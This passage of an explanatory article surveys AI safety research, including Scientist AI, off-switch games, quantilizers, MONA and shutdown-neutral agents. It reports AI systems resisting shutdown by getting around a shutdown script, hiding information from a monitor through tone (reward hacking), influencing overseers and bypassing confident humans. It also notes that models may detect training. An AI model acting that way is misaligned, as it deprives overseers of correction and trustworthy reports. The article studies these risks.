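One commenter suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry track and still fail in cold rain. Another commenter recommended safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, in which designers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, without describing everything the system should do.

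Much of this disagreement is about scope. Leveson's approach works much like the shield and suits systems whose dangerous states engineers can list. Byrnes is concerned with systems that will enter situations nobody has thought of. Achiam's side can point out that developers already write long specifications for chatbots that influence their behaviour. But on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a specification written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI system reaches only level 2 of 7, and a verifier cannot prove anything from it.

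### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 listed quantitative guarantees among its research priorities. One large public effort to develop them is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann has since taken over.

ARIA's original plan closely resembled the framework. One group of teams would build languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results. Nine teams had joined the applications group by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA hoped that demonstrating useful and provably safe systems would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

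ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the work on training specialised AI, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the software tools. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress proved this wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

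The programme now concentrates on tools for formal verification and on cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. The projects aim to contain AI agents and to verify software and hardware already in wide use, including code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes another call offering £2.5–3.5 million per team for security-critical components ready for real use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall protecting connections between parts of power grids and water systems.

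ARIA's change of direction shows that a gatekeeper protects people only if developers agree to use one, but it is not evidence that the mathematics fails. The change also moves the work to problems where specifications and world models are easiest to write, such as firewalls, whose inputs engineers can describe exactly. A verified firewall would limit what a dangerous model could attack, but it would not make the model safer. Hatfield-Dodds supports building verified software but says it is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

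Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme develops ways for people to audit both. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.

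## A predictor trained to have no goals

Guaranteed safe AI needs an exact definition of harm, because a verifier can't prove anything about harm without one. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and 2018 Turing Award winner, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that such a definition is essentially impossible where people and society are involved. He instead proposes training a predictor that interprets harm in ordinary language, gives less confident answers where the meaning is unclear, and has no goals that could bias it. Bengio calls the design Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues for its safety.

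Bengio and his colleagues think current language models acquire unintended goals in two ways. Pretraining teaches models to imitate human text, including text by people who are trying to survive, persuade or deceive. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs for their effect on whoever scores them. Bengio compares a predictor trained to have no goals to a climate model, whose forecast does not depend on whether people will respond foolishly. Such a predictor could likewise forecast how a liar will behave without lying itself.

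### Keeping facts apart from claims

The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation, rewrites the training data so that every record is a true statement. Direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs appear as facts. Almost everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record of what a source said and when. A web page's claim that the Earth is flat becomes "this page stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false.

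The predictor, *Q*, then learns to estimate the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior:

*P_n*(*y*|*x*) = *P*₀(*y*|*x*, *D_n*)

Here *D_n* is the set of *n* rewritten records, and *P*₀ is the prior, which assigns a probability to every possible account of the world before any data arrive. This prior might favour accounts with short descriptions.

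Suppose the probability that a food supplement works is 20% before anyone comments on it. The manufacturer would advertise it as effective either way, so a thousand advertisements leave the probability at 20%. An independent laboratory would report success 80% of the time if the supplement works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so a favourable report raises the probability to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. A model trained to imitate these documents might mostly repeat the advertisements.

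Few statements about politics or psychology come with verified answers. Training therefore requires the predictor, whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, to consider "X is true" as a *latent variable*, an unobserved statement that may help explain the record. The predictor uses the verified theorems and program outputs mainly to learn the form of a factual statement, so that people can later use that form to ask about other subjects. This works only if the form keeps its meaning in subjects without verified answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that it will, because one underlying fact can explain many separate reports, but they list this as an assumption to test.

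A second trained component, the explainer, proposes which latent variables to consider. Asked whether a bridge will close next month, it might propose "inspectors found a crack". If the predictor gives the crack a probability of 70%, and closure a probability of 90% with a crack and 20% without one, the answer is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%

The user can also see the proposed cause. An explanation that sounds good but does not support the answer should make the probabilities inconsistent, which the training objective penalises.

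### Withholding dangerous answers

Ordinary code around the predictor, the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor how likely a harm *H* is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the answer does not. It withholds the answer if

logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold) ≥ α

where logit *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and α is a threshold that people choose. On this scale, an increase from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as an increase from 10% to 53%.

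LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the two harm probabilities would differ by about 3.7 in logits, and any reasonable threshold would block the answer.

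The guardrail is only as reliable as the predictor's estimates. If the predictor wrongly assigns harm the same probability in both cases, the difference is zero and the guardrail lets the answer through, even if that probability is 50%.

### Training without regard to consequences

Training is *consequence-invariant* if nothing in it rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects that deploying its answers would have. Reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes is not consequence-invariant, because it strengthens outputs that lead to preferred results.

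Suppose two predictors fit past data on banks equally well, but one is more alarmist. When it is deployed, its warnings cause customers to withdraw their money, the banks fail, and its forecasts come true. A developer who keeps whichever predictor forecasts better after deployment will choose the alarmist one. Under consequence-invariant training, the developer is allowed to compare them only on the fixed past data, where they tie.

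Earlier proposals for an AI "oracle" that only answers questions often involved training it with rewards for accurate forecasts. Bengio objects that such an oracle could improve its score by making the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by getting people to kill one another. Training on a fixed dataset does not reward this, and it would also remove the pressure that appears to have made OpenAI's o3 more reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

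The predictor may still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, and the scaffold may act on these answers under explicit, audited rules. Developers may add observed consequences to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. But they may not choose later predictors based on the results of using earlier ones. A company that develops whichever version its customers like best would break this rule, even if every training run obeyed it.

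Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σ*Q* be the predictor *Q* with its questions relabelled accordingly. Training must then satisfy

Pr(σ*Q_t* | σ*Q_*(*t*−1)) = Pr(*Q_t* | *Q_*(*t*−1))

for every step *t*, so that it treats a predictor and its reshuffled version alike. The posterior itself is unchanged by such reshuffling.

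Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's published forecasts affect which way it goes. Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged, so a predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides. It can still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse. They call the requirement strong and hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they leave open how the mathematical definition relates to the informal rule.

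### A bound on dangerous predictors

With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, and if the posterior behind a guardrail is safe, the finished system is safe too. But real training stops before the predictor reaches the posterior, and it might produce a dangerous predictor along the way. The paper's main theorem covers every step of training.

A predictor counts as *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the logit of harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The theorem groups predictors into narrow bands with about the same training loss and uses two quantities:

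- *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band.

At any step, the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor is then

Σ_*B* P(band *B*) × P(dangerous | band *B*) ≤ Σ_*B* P(band *B*) × *C*_bad × *R*_shell = *C*_bad × *R*_shell

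The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. The proof is short, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on whether the two quantities are small.

Here is an invented illustration. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, *R*_shell is 10⁻⁹. If training makes dangerous predictors up to 10,000 times as common, the bound is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁴ = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. Other values of *C*_bad give:

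| *C*_bad | Bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | one in a billion |
| 10⁴ | one in 100,000 |
| 10⁸ | 10% |
| 10⁹ or more | 100%, so no information |

Even weak selection could produce the case in the last row. If each training step raised the odds of a dangerous predictor by 1%, those odds would rise from one in a billion to one to one after about 2,080 steps.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

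In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) illustrated the rarity argument with the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A harmful plan that has to get past a guardrail many times would be similarly unlikely to succeed by accident.

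Go programs still win because their training rewards winning. If a predictor's training objective favoured harm in the same way, the bands with the lowest loss would be full of dangerous predictors and *R*_shell would be close to 1. The rarity argument therefore requires an objective that does not favour harm.

It also requires that errors do not all come from one cause. Bengio and colleagues consider a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with 100 wrong safety judgements needed to harm each one. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. If a single flaw causes all the errors, the share is still 1%. They say the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

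An appendix makes the argument geometrically. Suppose a predictor's errors have a fixed total size and are equally likely to point in any direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for a particular harm. On average, those 100 contain 1% of the squared error. By the appendix's formula, the chance that they contain at least 10% is below 10⁻³¹³. Bengio and colleagues accept that harmful errors may not be this rare if they lie in directions that hardly affect the loss. Neural networks also tend to make related errors on related questions, so treating all directions as equally likely may be far too optimistic.

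The argument about *C*_bad is less developed. Without a signal about consequences, training could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something the algorithm can detect, such as gradients or the shape of the loss. But such a correlation need not be unlikely. For example, training might favour errors that follow a simple rule over scattered ones, and "this kind of answer is never harmful" is a simple rule.

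A related objection is that training could produce an *inner optimiser*, a process inside the network that pursues a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to cause a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare and training penalises them whatever their cause. But an inner optimiser is a single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors. The reply therefore holds only if networks that contain one are themselves rare and training does not make them much more common, which nobody has shown.

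Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the probability of a system achieving a difficult, harmful goal of its own would be astronomically small. The paper supports a weaker, conditional claim, because it states that neither *R*_shell nor *C*_bad can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of *R*_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove it. Sampling would be especially hard in the bands that matter most, because a network with random weights almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

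### What the paper does not establish

The theorem covers only harm that arises from the predictor's own hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues say that they do not establish:

- safety against people who use an honest predictor to do harm
- safety against honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- the safety of agents built on top of the predictor
- safety when several predictors interact
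- a finished algorithm for contextualising data
- full access to what the predictor has learned
- protection against hostile queries, or against a prior or dataset that someone has designed to cause harm

They also assume that the guardrail works over a whole deployment when it uses the exact posterior. Checking answers one at a time does not ensure this. If each of 1,000 answers raised the logit of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the logit would rise by 10 and the odds would be multiplied by about 22,000. A risk of one in a million would become about 2%. Designers would need to show how the effects combine, and to divide an overall risk budget among the answers.

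Harms that are missing from the data raise a different problem. Suppose a new material gives off toxic dust, but no record suggests that anything like it is dangerous. The posterior may assign a high probability to the material being safe, and a perfect predictor would give the same probability. This predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, because danger is measured with the same posterior. Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest predictor represents its uncertainty, so the guardrail can be cautious. This helps when the data contain some evidence of a hazard, but not when they contain none or are misleading.

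At Bengio's talk, an audience member asked about attackers who plant false statements in the training data. Bengio answered that doubtful text would enter the data only as a claim by its source, so the predictor could explain the claim without accepting it. That should limit the effect of ordinary misinformation. The 2026 paper does not rule out attacks on the software that sorts facts from claims, or on the training data as a whole.

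### Eliciting latent knowledge

A predictor may also detect a hazard but not report it. Suppose a model has inferred from sensor data that a bridge is cracked, although every inspection report calls it sound. If the model was trained to predict reports, it may answer "the bridge is sound" because an inspector would write that. Developers can't easily correct this through training because they have no labels for what the model has inferred. ARC described this in 2021 as the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

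Scientist AI addresses this by posing the question in factual form. The predictor learns from the start to distinguish "Is the bridge cracked?" from "Would an inspector say that the bridge is cracked?" Its latent variables are also sentences in ordinary language, so people can ask about them without first finding them among the network's activations.

Bengio says this does not fully solve the problem, but argues that the remaining failure is tolerable. The predictor might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, but its confident answers should be reliable given enough data and computation. For a small number ρ, the paper counts a failure whenever *Q* is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or when the corresponding error occurs near zero. With ρ = 0.1, it is a failure if *Q* is 96% when the posterior is only 85%. The share of such failures should shrink towards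 zero as training continues.

Future harm is neither certain nor impossible, so "true" and "false" are not suitable answers. But the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is either true or false, and the same reasoning applies to it. If the predictor can't confirm this statement, the guardrail can withhold the answer.

The result holds on average over the questions the system will receive, so it allows confident errors on rare questions. Someone trying to get past the guardrail would look for those questions. The result also assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice.

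Two further gaps are that a network could hold information it never expresses in sentences, and that a sentence could gradually come to mean something different inside the network. Bengio named the second gap when asked at his talk which part of the programme might prove hardest. He suggested testing whether the predictor's statements mean what they would mean to an ordinary language model.

### Predictions that change the outcome

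If voters trust an AI system, its election forecast may decide the election. Scientist AI treats each released forecast as an action and asks what would happen if the scaffold released it. A forecast *q* is consistent if

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, the scaffold releases *q*)

Suppose any forecast above 50% makes a candidate's chance of winning 90%, and any other forecast makes it 10%. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are then both consistent, because each matches the chance it produces. If voters instead react against the forecast, so that any forecast above 50% lowers the chance to 10% and any other raises it to 90%, no forecast is consistent.

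When several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. When no forecast is consistent, it can release the one with the smallest discrepancy. Using an explicit rule avoids leaving the choice to a hidden preference in the predictor, and auditors can inspect the rule. But in the first example, whoever writes the rule may be choosing the winner of the election.

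### Building an agent on the predictor

Companies mostly want agents that carry out tasks. In the short term, Bengio plans to use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks existing agents' actions when their predicted risk is too high. In the longer term, he claims, developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent with the same kind of safety guarantee. The scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent would choose actions based on those estimates. The agent could also choose experiments by how much information about the world they are likely to provide, and the guardrail could reject harmful ones.

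An agent that searches for good actions may also find the guardrail's mistakes, just as optimising an imperfect reward selects for its errors. Bengio agrees that no guardrail can withstand a fully adversarial agent. He proposes using the same network for the agent and the guardrail, estimating how uncertain each safety judgement is, and training the agent not to exploit cases where that uncertainty is high.

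This might work, but the July paper does not prove it. The paper leaves agents for later work and warns that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove. In April, Bengio described the mathematics for agents as recent work he had not discussed much. So the claim that a capable agent can keep the predictor's guarantees has much less support than the theorem about the predictor alone.

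### Results, cost and timing

LawZero does not appear to have published any results from a Scientist AI prototype by late November 2026. Its *Research* page lists none, but the page is incomplete, since it also omits the July safety paper. The only experiment described there tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers masked some of a model's activations at one sentence, or added random noise to them, and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes use such masking in training, the researchers suggest that models might be able to detect when they are being trained. This matters for testing AI systems in general, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

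Bengio described two planned experiments in April. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model with the new objective and measure whether deception falls as training continues. Fine-tuning is cheaper than training a model of the same size from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch.

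In early work, most of the open models that LawZero tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the new objective had made the model less capable.

Bengio expects the approach to cost about as much as current methods at the same scale, because it uses the same kinds of network and mostly the same text. He also expects better reasoning, since the predictor has to find causes that still hold when circumstances change. The paper argues that rewriting the data loses no information, because a good enough predictor could in principle reproduce ordinary next-word predictions. None of this shows that the new objective will train as efficiently as the old one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours,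 doubted the claim about capability because companies would presumably invest more in the method if it were better. Bengio replied that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

According to Wiblin, critics also doubt that the approach would be so technically sound in practice, and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. He put to Bengio the case for improving current methods first. If fixing the worst problems lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, that is a reduction of 40 percentage points, and eliminating the remaining risk would remove only 10 more. Bengio answered that developers should do both, since research on the alternative costs a fraction of what companies now spend. He does not claim that it will succeed, but considers even a 1% chance of everyone dying unacceptable.

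A guardrail could be useful before the full system is ready. Wiblin pointed out that a monitor built differently from the agent it watches may be less likely to share the agent's faults, even if the monitor is less intelligent. Bengio thinks a guardrail needs less computation than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. If it had to match the agent's ability, training both would roughly double the cost.

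A competitive agent would require training at the scale of the leading companies, which Bengio expects to cost billions of dollars. As of April, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped to receive hundreds of millions from governments. In July, NVIDIA donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

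## Agents with limited or uncertain objectives

Several designs start from an agent rather than a predictor without goals, but change what the agent optimises. The agent may be unsure of its goal, choose a good action instead of the best one, look only one step ahead, or have no preference about how long it runs. A more recent proposal limits what the agent can believe. Researchers have tried short-sighted training, neutrality about running time and limited beliefs in small experiments on language models. The main results for the other two designs are mathematical.

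### An agent that is unsure what people want

In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to maximise what a human values without knowing exactly what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses a small version of this game to work out when the robot would let the human switch it off. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

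Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which, but the robot does not. Its options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human stops the action only when it is bad. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, then

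E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

so the robot never loses by deferring to a human who always judges correctly. It gains whenever it thinks the action might be either good or bad. Nobody has to program a separate respect for the off switch.

Real people make mistakes. Let *p* be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose the human decides wrongly a fraction ε of the time. Deferring beats acting at once only if

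20(1 − *p*)(1 − ε) > 10*p*ε

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit the human wrongly blocks. As the robot becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% (it then switches itself off) |
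| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% (it then acts alone) |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% (it then acts alone) |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% (it then acts alone) |

A robot that has learned a great deal may therefore bypass a human who is right 97% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The table shows that a robot with some uncertainty may still bypass the human.

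Defenders can reply that a robot that is 99.9% sure its action is good serves people better by ignoring a mistaken command, but this holds only if its confidence is justified. Suppose the robot's prior was wrong and the true chance that the action is good is still 60%. If the human errs 1% of the time, the robot acts alone and gets −2 on average, when deferring would have given 5.86. The robot cannot detect the mistake from its own calculation, which uses the same wrong probabilities.

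Another reply, from *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), is that a request to stop is itself evidence of danger. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, and a human who errs 5% of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to about 84%. If the bad outcome is worth −20, continuing still has an expected value of about 5, so the robot would ignore the request. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, the expected value is about −150, and the robot would stop. A request is therefore most likely to stop the robot when the potential harm is greatest. Sven Neth (2025) argues that this kind of reasoning still does not guarantee that the robot allows shutdown.

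All these calculations assume that the robot's objective is whatever the human values. Developers would have to instil that objective through training, and a network that had learned some other goal would have no such reason to defer. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly aligned agent is still very different from one so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is plausible for models that have learned a good deal about human preferences and care about them, but it is an expectation about what training produces and does not follow from the mathematics of the game.

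### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses among good actions instead of searching for the best possible one. It starts from a trusted *base distribution*, such as the probabilities that a careful person would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. It imitates the base distribution when *q* = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximiser as *q* approaches zero.

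The safety argument takes two lines. Discarding everything outside the best fraction *q* can multiply the probability of a remaining action by at most 1/*q*. Multiplying each probability by the action's cost and adding up gives

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / *q*

for any cost that is never negative. If the base has a one in a million chance of disaster and *q* is 1%, the agent's chance is at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. The bound is reached only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe, although nobody has inspected any particular apple.

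A quantilising agent gives up some performance in exchange for safety. If the value of base actions follows a normal distribution, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Narrowing the choice to the top 0.01% raises this to about 4.0, but weakens the bound on the probability of disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 100. If a task needs a plan that the base would almost never produce, a quantilising agent will almost never find it.

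Developers already do something close to this with language models. A developer who generates *N* answers and keeps the best one multiplies the probability of any answer by at most *N*, so the same bound holds with *N* in place of 1/*q*. The base distribution is the language model itself, so the developer needs to know how often it produces something harmful. By the rule of three, showing a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million samples with no harmful output.

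Quantilisation is harder to apply to long tasks. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and the base distribution takes each with probability 1%, so the chance of all three is one in a million. An agent that quantilises over whole plans with *q* = 1% has at most a one in 10,000 chance of disaster. If it quantilises at each step separately, every step could become certain, and the bound rises to 100%. Designers therefore need a trusted distribution over complete plans, and few tasks have enough examples to provide one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts quantilisation to reinforcement learning, with a threshold that the designers set. It leaves open when an agent could adjust that threshold as it learns.

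### Rewarding one step at a time

A quantilising agent can still follow a harmful plan if its base distribution contains one. Google DeepMind's MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) instead removes the incentive to build up such a plan over several steps. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved score (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025).

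Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the total of current and future rewards:

*r*_*i* + γ*r*_(*i*+1) + γ²*r*_(*i*+2) + …

where γ is a discount of at most 1. MONA maximises only

*r*ᴵ_*i* + *r*ᴬ_*i*

The agent's objective has two terms. The first is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must give approval without seeing how the action turned out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

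Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9 in the first step, because the overseer checks only whether they are correct. The program then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so it favours neither. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in general, a MONA agent has no incentive at any step to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

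The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests, scored well on them, and did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the team had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not notice. Under MONA,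 the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

MONA prevented this without anyone having to detect the code, which is its main advantage over training against a monitor. But the protection disappeared when the team based approval on results, using the score a frozen copy of the model got when it finished each task. The model then learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would infer the nationality.

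MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model that already tended to hack might continue to do so.

MONA also limits an agent's capabilities. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it beforehand, so MONA would probably not have taught it. In a simple grid game, Farquhar and colleagues found that longer planning horizons made reward hacking more likely, but that when approval was unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose risks they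 considered limited. Claude models have since broken into outside systems during tests, and developers might weigh the trade-off differently now.

### No preference about when to stop

An agent with the wrong goal would be less dangerous if it reliably let people switch it off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. If such an agent liked paperclips, it would prefer a two-step life with more of them to a two-step life with fewer, but would have no preference between a two-step life and a three-step life.

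Here, an agent has no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random and keeps doing so when one of them improves. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A single utility score cannot represent this, because if two options have equal scores, improving one gives it the higher score. Earlier theorems suggesting that agents will usually want to prevent or cause their own shutdown assume that an agent with no preference between two options will always prefer one of them once it improves.

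It may seem that this agent would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that real choices are uncertain, so both resisting and allowing shutdown leave every length of life possible. He proves that, under an additional condition that competent agents should meet, the agent will not pay any cost to make one length more likely than another. In his example, resisting costs one paperclip:

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down after one step | Paperclips if shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
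|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length and allows shutdown because doing so is better in both columns. The proof requires resisting to be worse for each length. If copying itself to another server also let the agent make ten paperclips in the second step, and no permitted action did as well, the proof would not apply.

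Another worry is that someone could exploit such an agent through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, which might give it a reason to acquire ordinary preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid being exploited by making a plan and keeping to it.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way. An agent plays the same small game 32 times without remembering earlier attempts. In each attempt it can press a button that delays shutdown, and it earns rewards for collecting coins. The training multiplies each reward by

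λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*)

where *i* is the number of the attempt, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long game four times in a row gets 0.81 of the usual reward for choosing it a fifth time, and 1.23 times the usual reward for switching. Since it cannot remember its choices, the best it can do is choose at random.

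On new games, these agents chose between lengths fairly randomly and collected about 74% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen. Agents with ordinary rewards collected 64–67% and always chose the same length in a given game. After fine-tuning on written versions of the game, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, took the best long option on 436 of 1,000 new prompts and the best short option on the other 564.

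In a further test, the language model could gain more expected reward by influencing its human overseer. The version trained with ordinary rewards chose to influence the overseer in 91% of 100 prompts, and the version trained with the new rewards did so in 47%. This is a large drop, but 47% is about what choosing at random between two options would give. Thornley's theory predicts that the agent will keep human oversight every time. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether their agents follow the theory when outcomes are uncertain.

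Thorstad objects mainly that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose the short game offers a coin worth 2 and the long game a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always gets 4, while a perfectly neutral one, which chooses each game equally often, averages 3. If the long game's coin were worth 400, the averages would be 400 and 201. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but their measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score because it compares each agent only with the best result for the game length it chose. Thornley answers that an agent in the real world would act as if it could not change its chance of being shut down, and could still plan and carry out long tasks on that basis. Nobody has yet shown this experimentally.

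Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be richer if they didn't pay. This person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers staying out of jail. His agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life.

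The case for accepting this drawback depends partly on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that a script would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions account for much of the resistance, and notes that nothing serious was at stake in the task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes wider testing possible by inserting stop requests into recordings of agents at work. The requests carry a signature that the agent can check, so a refusal is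 less likely to reflect doubt about who sent them.

### Limiting what an agent can believe

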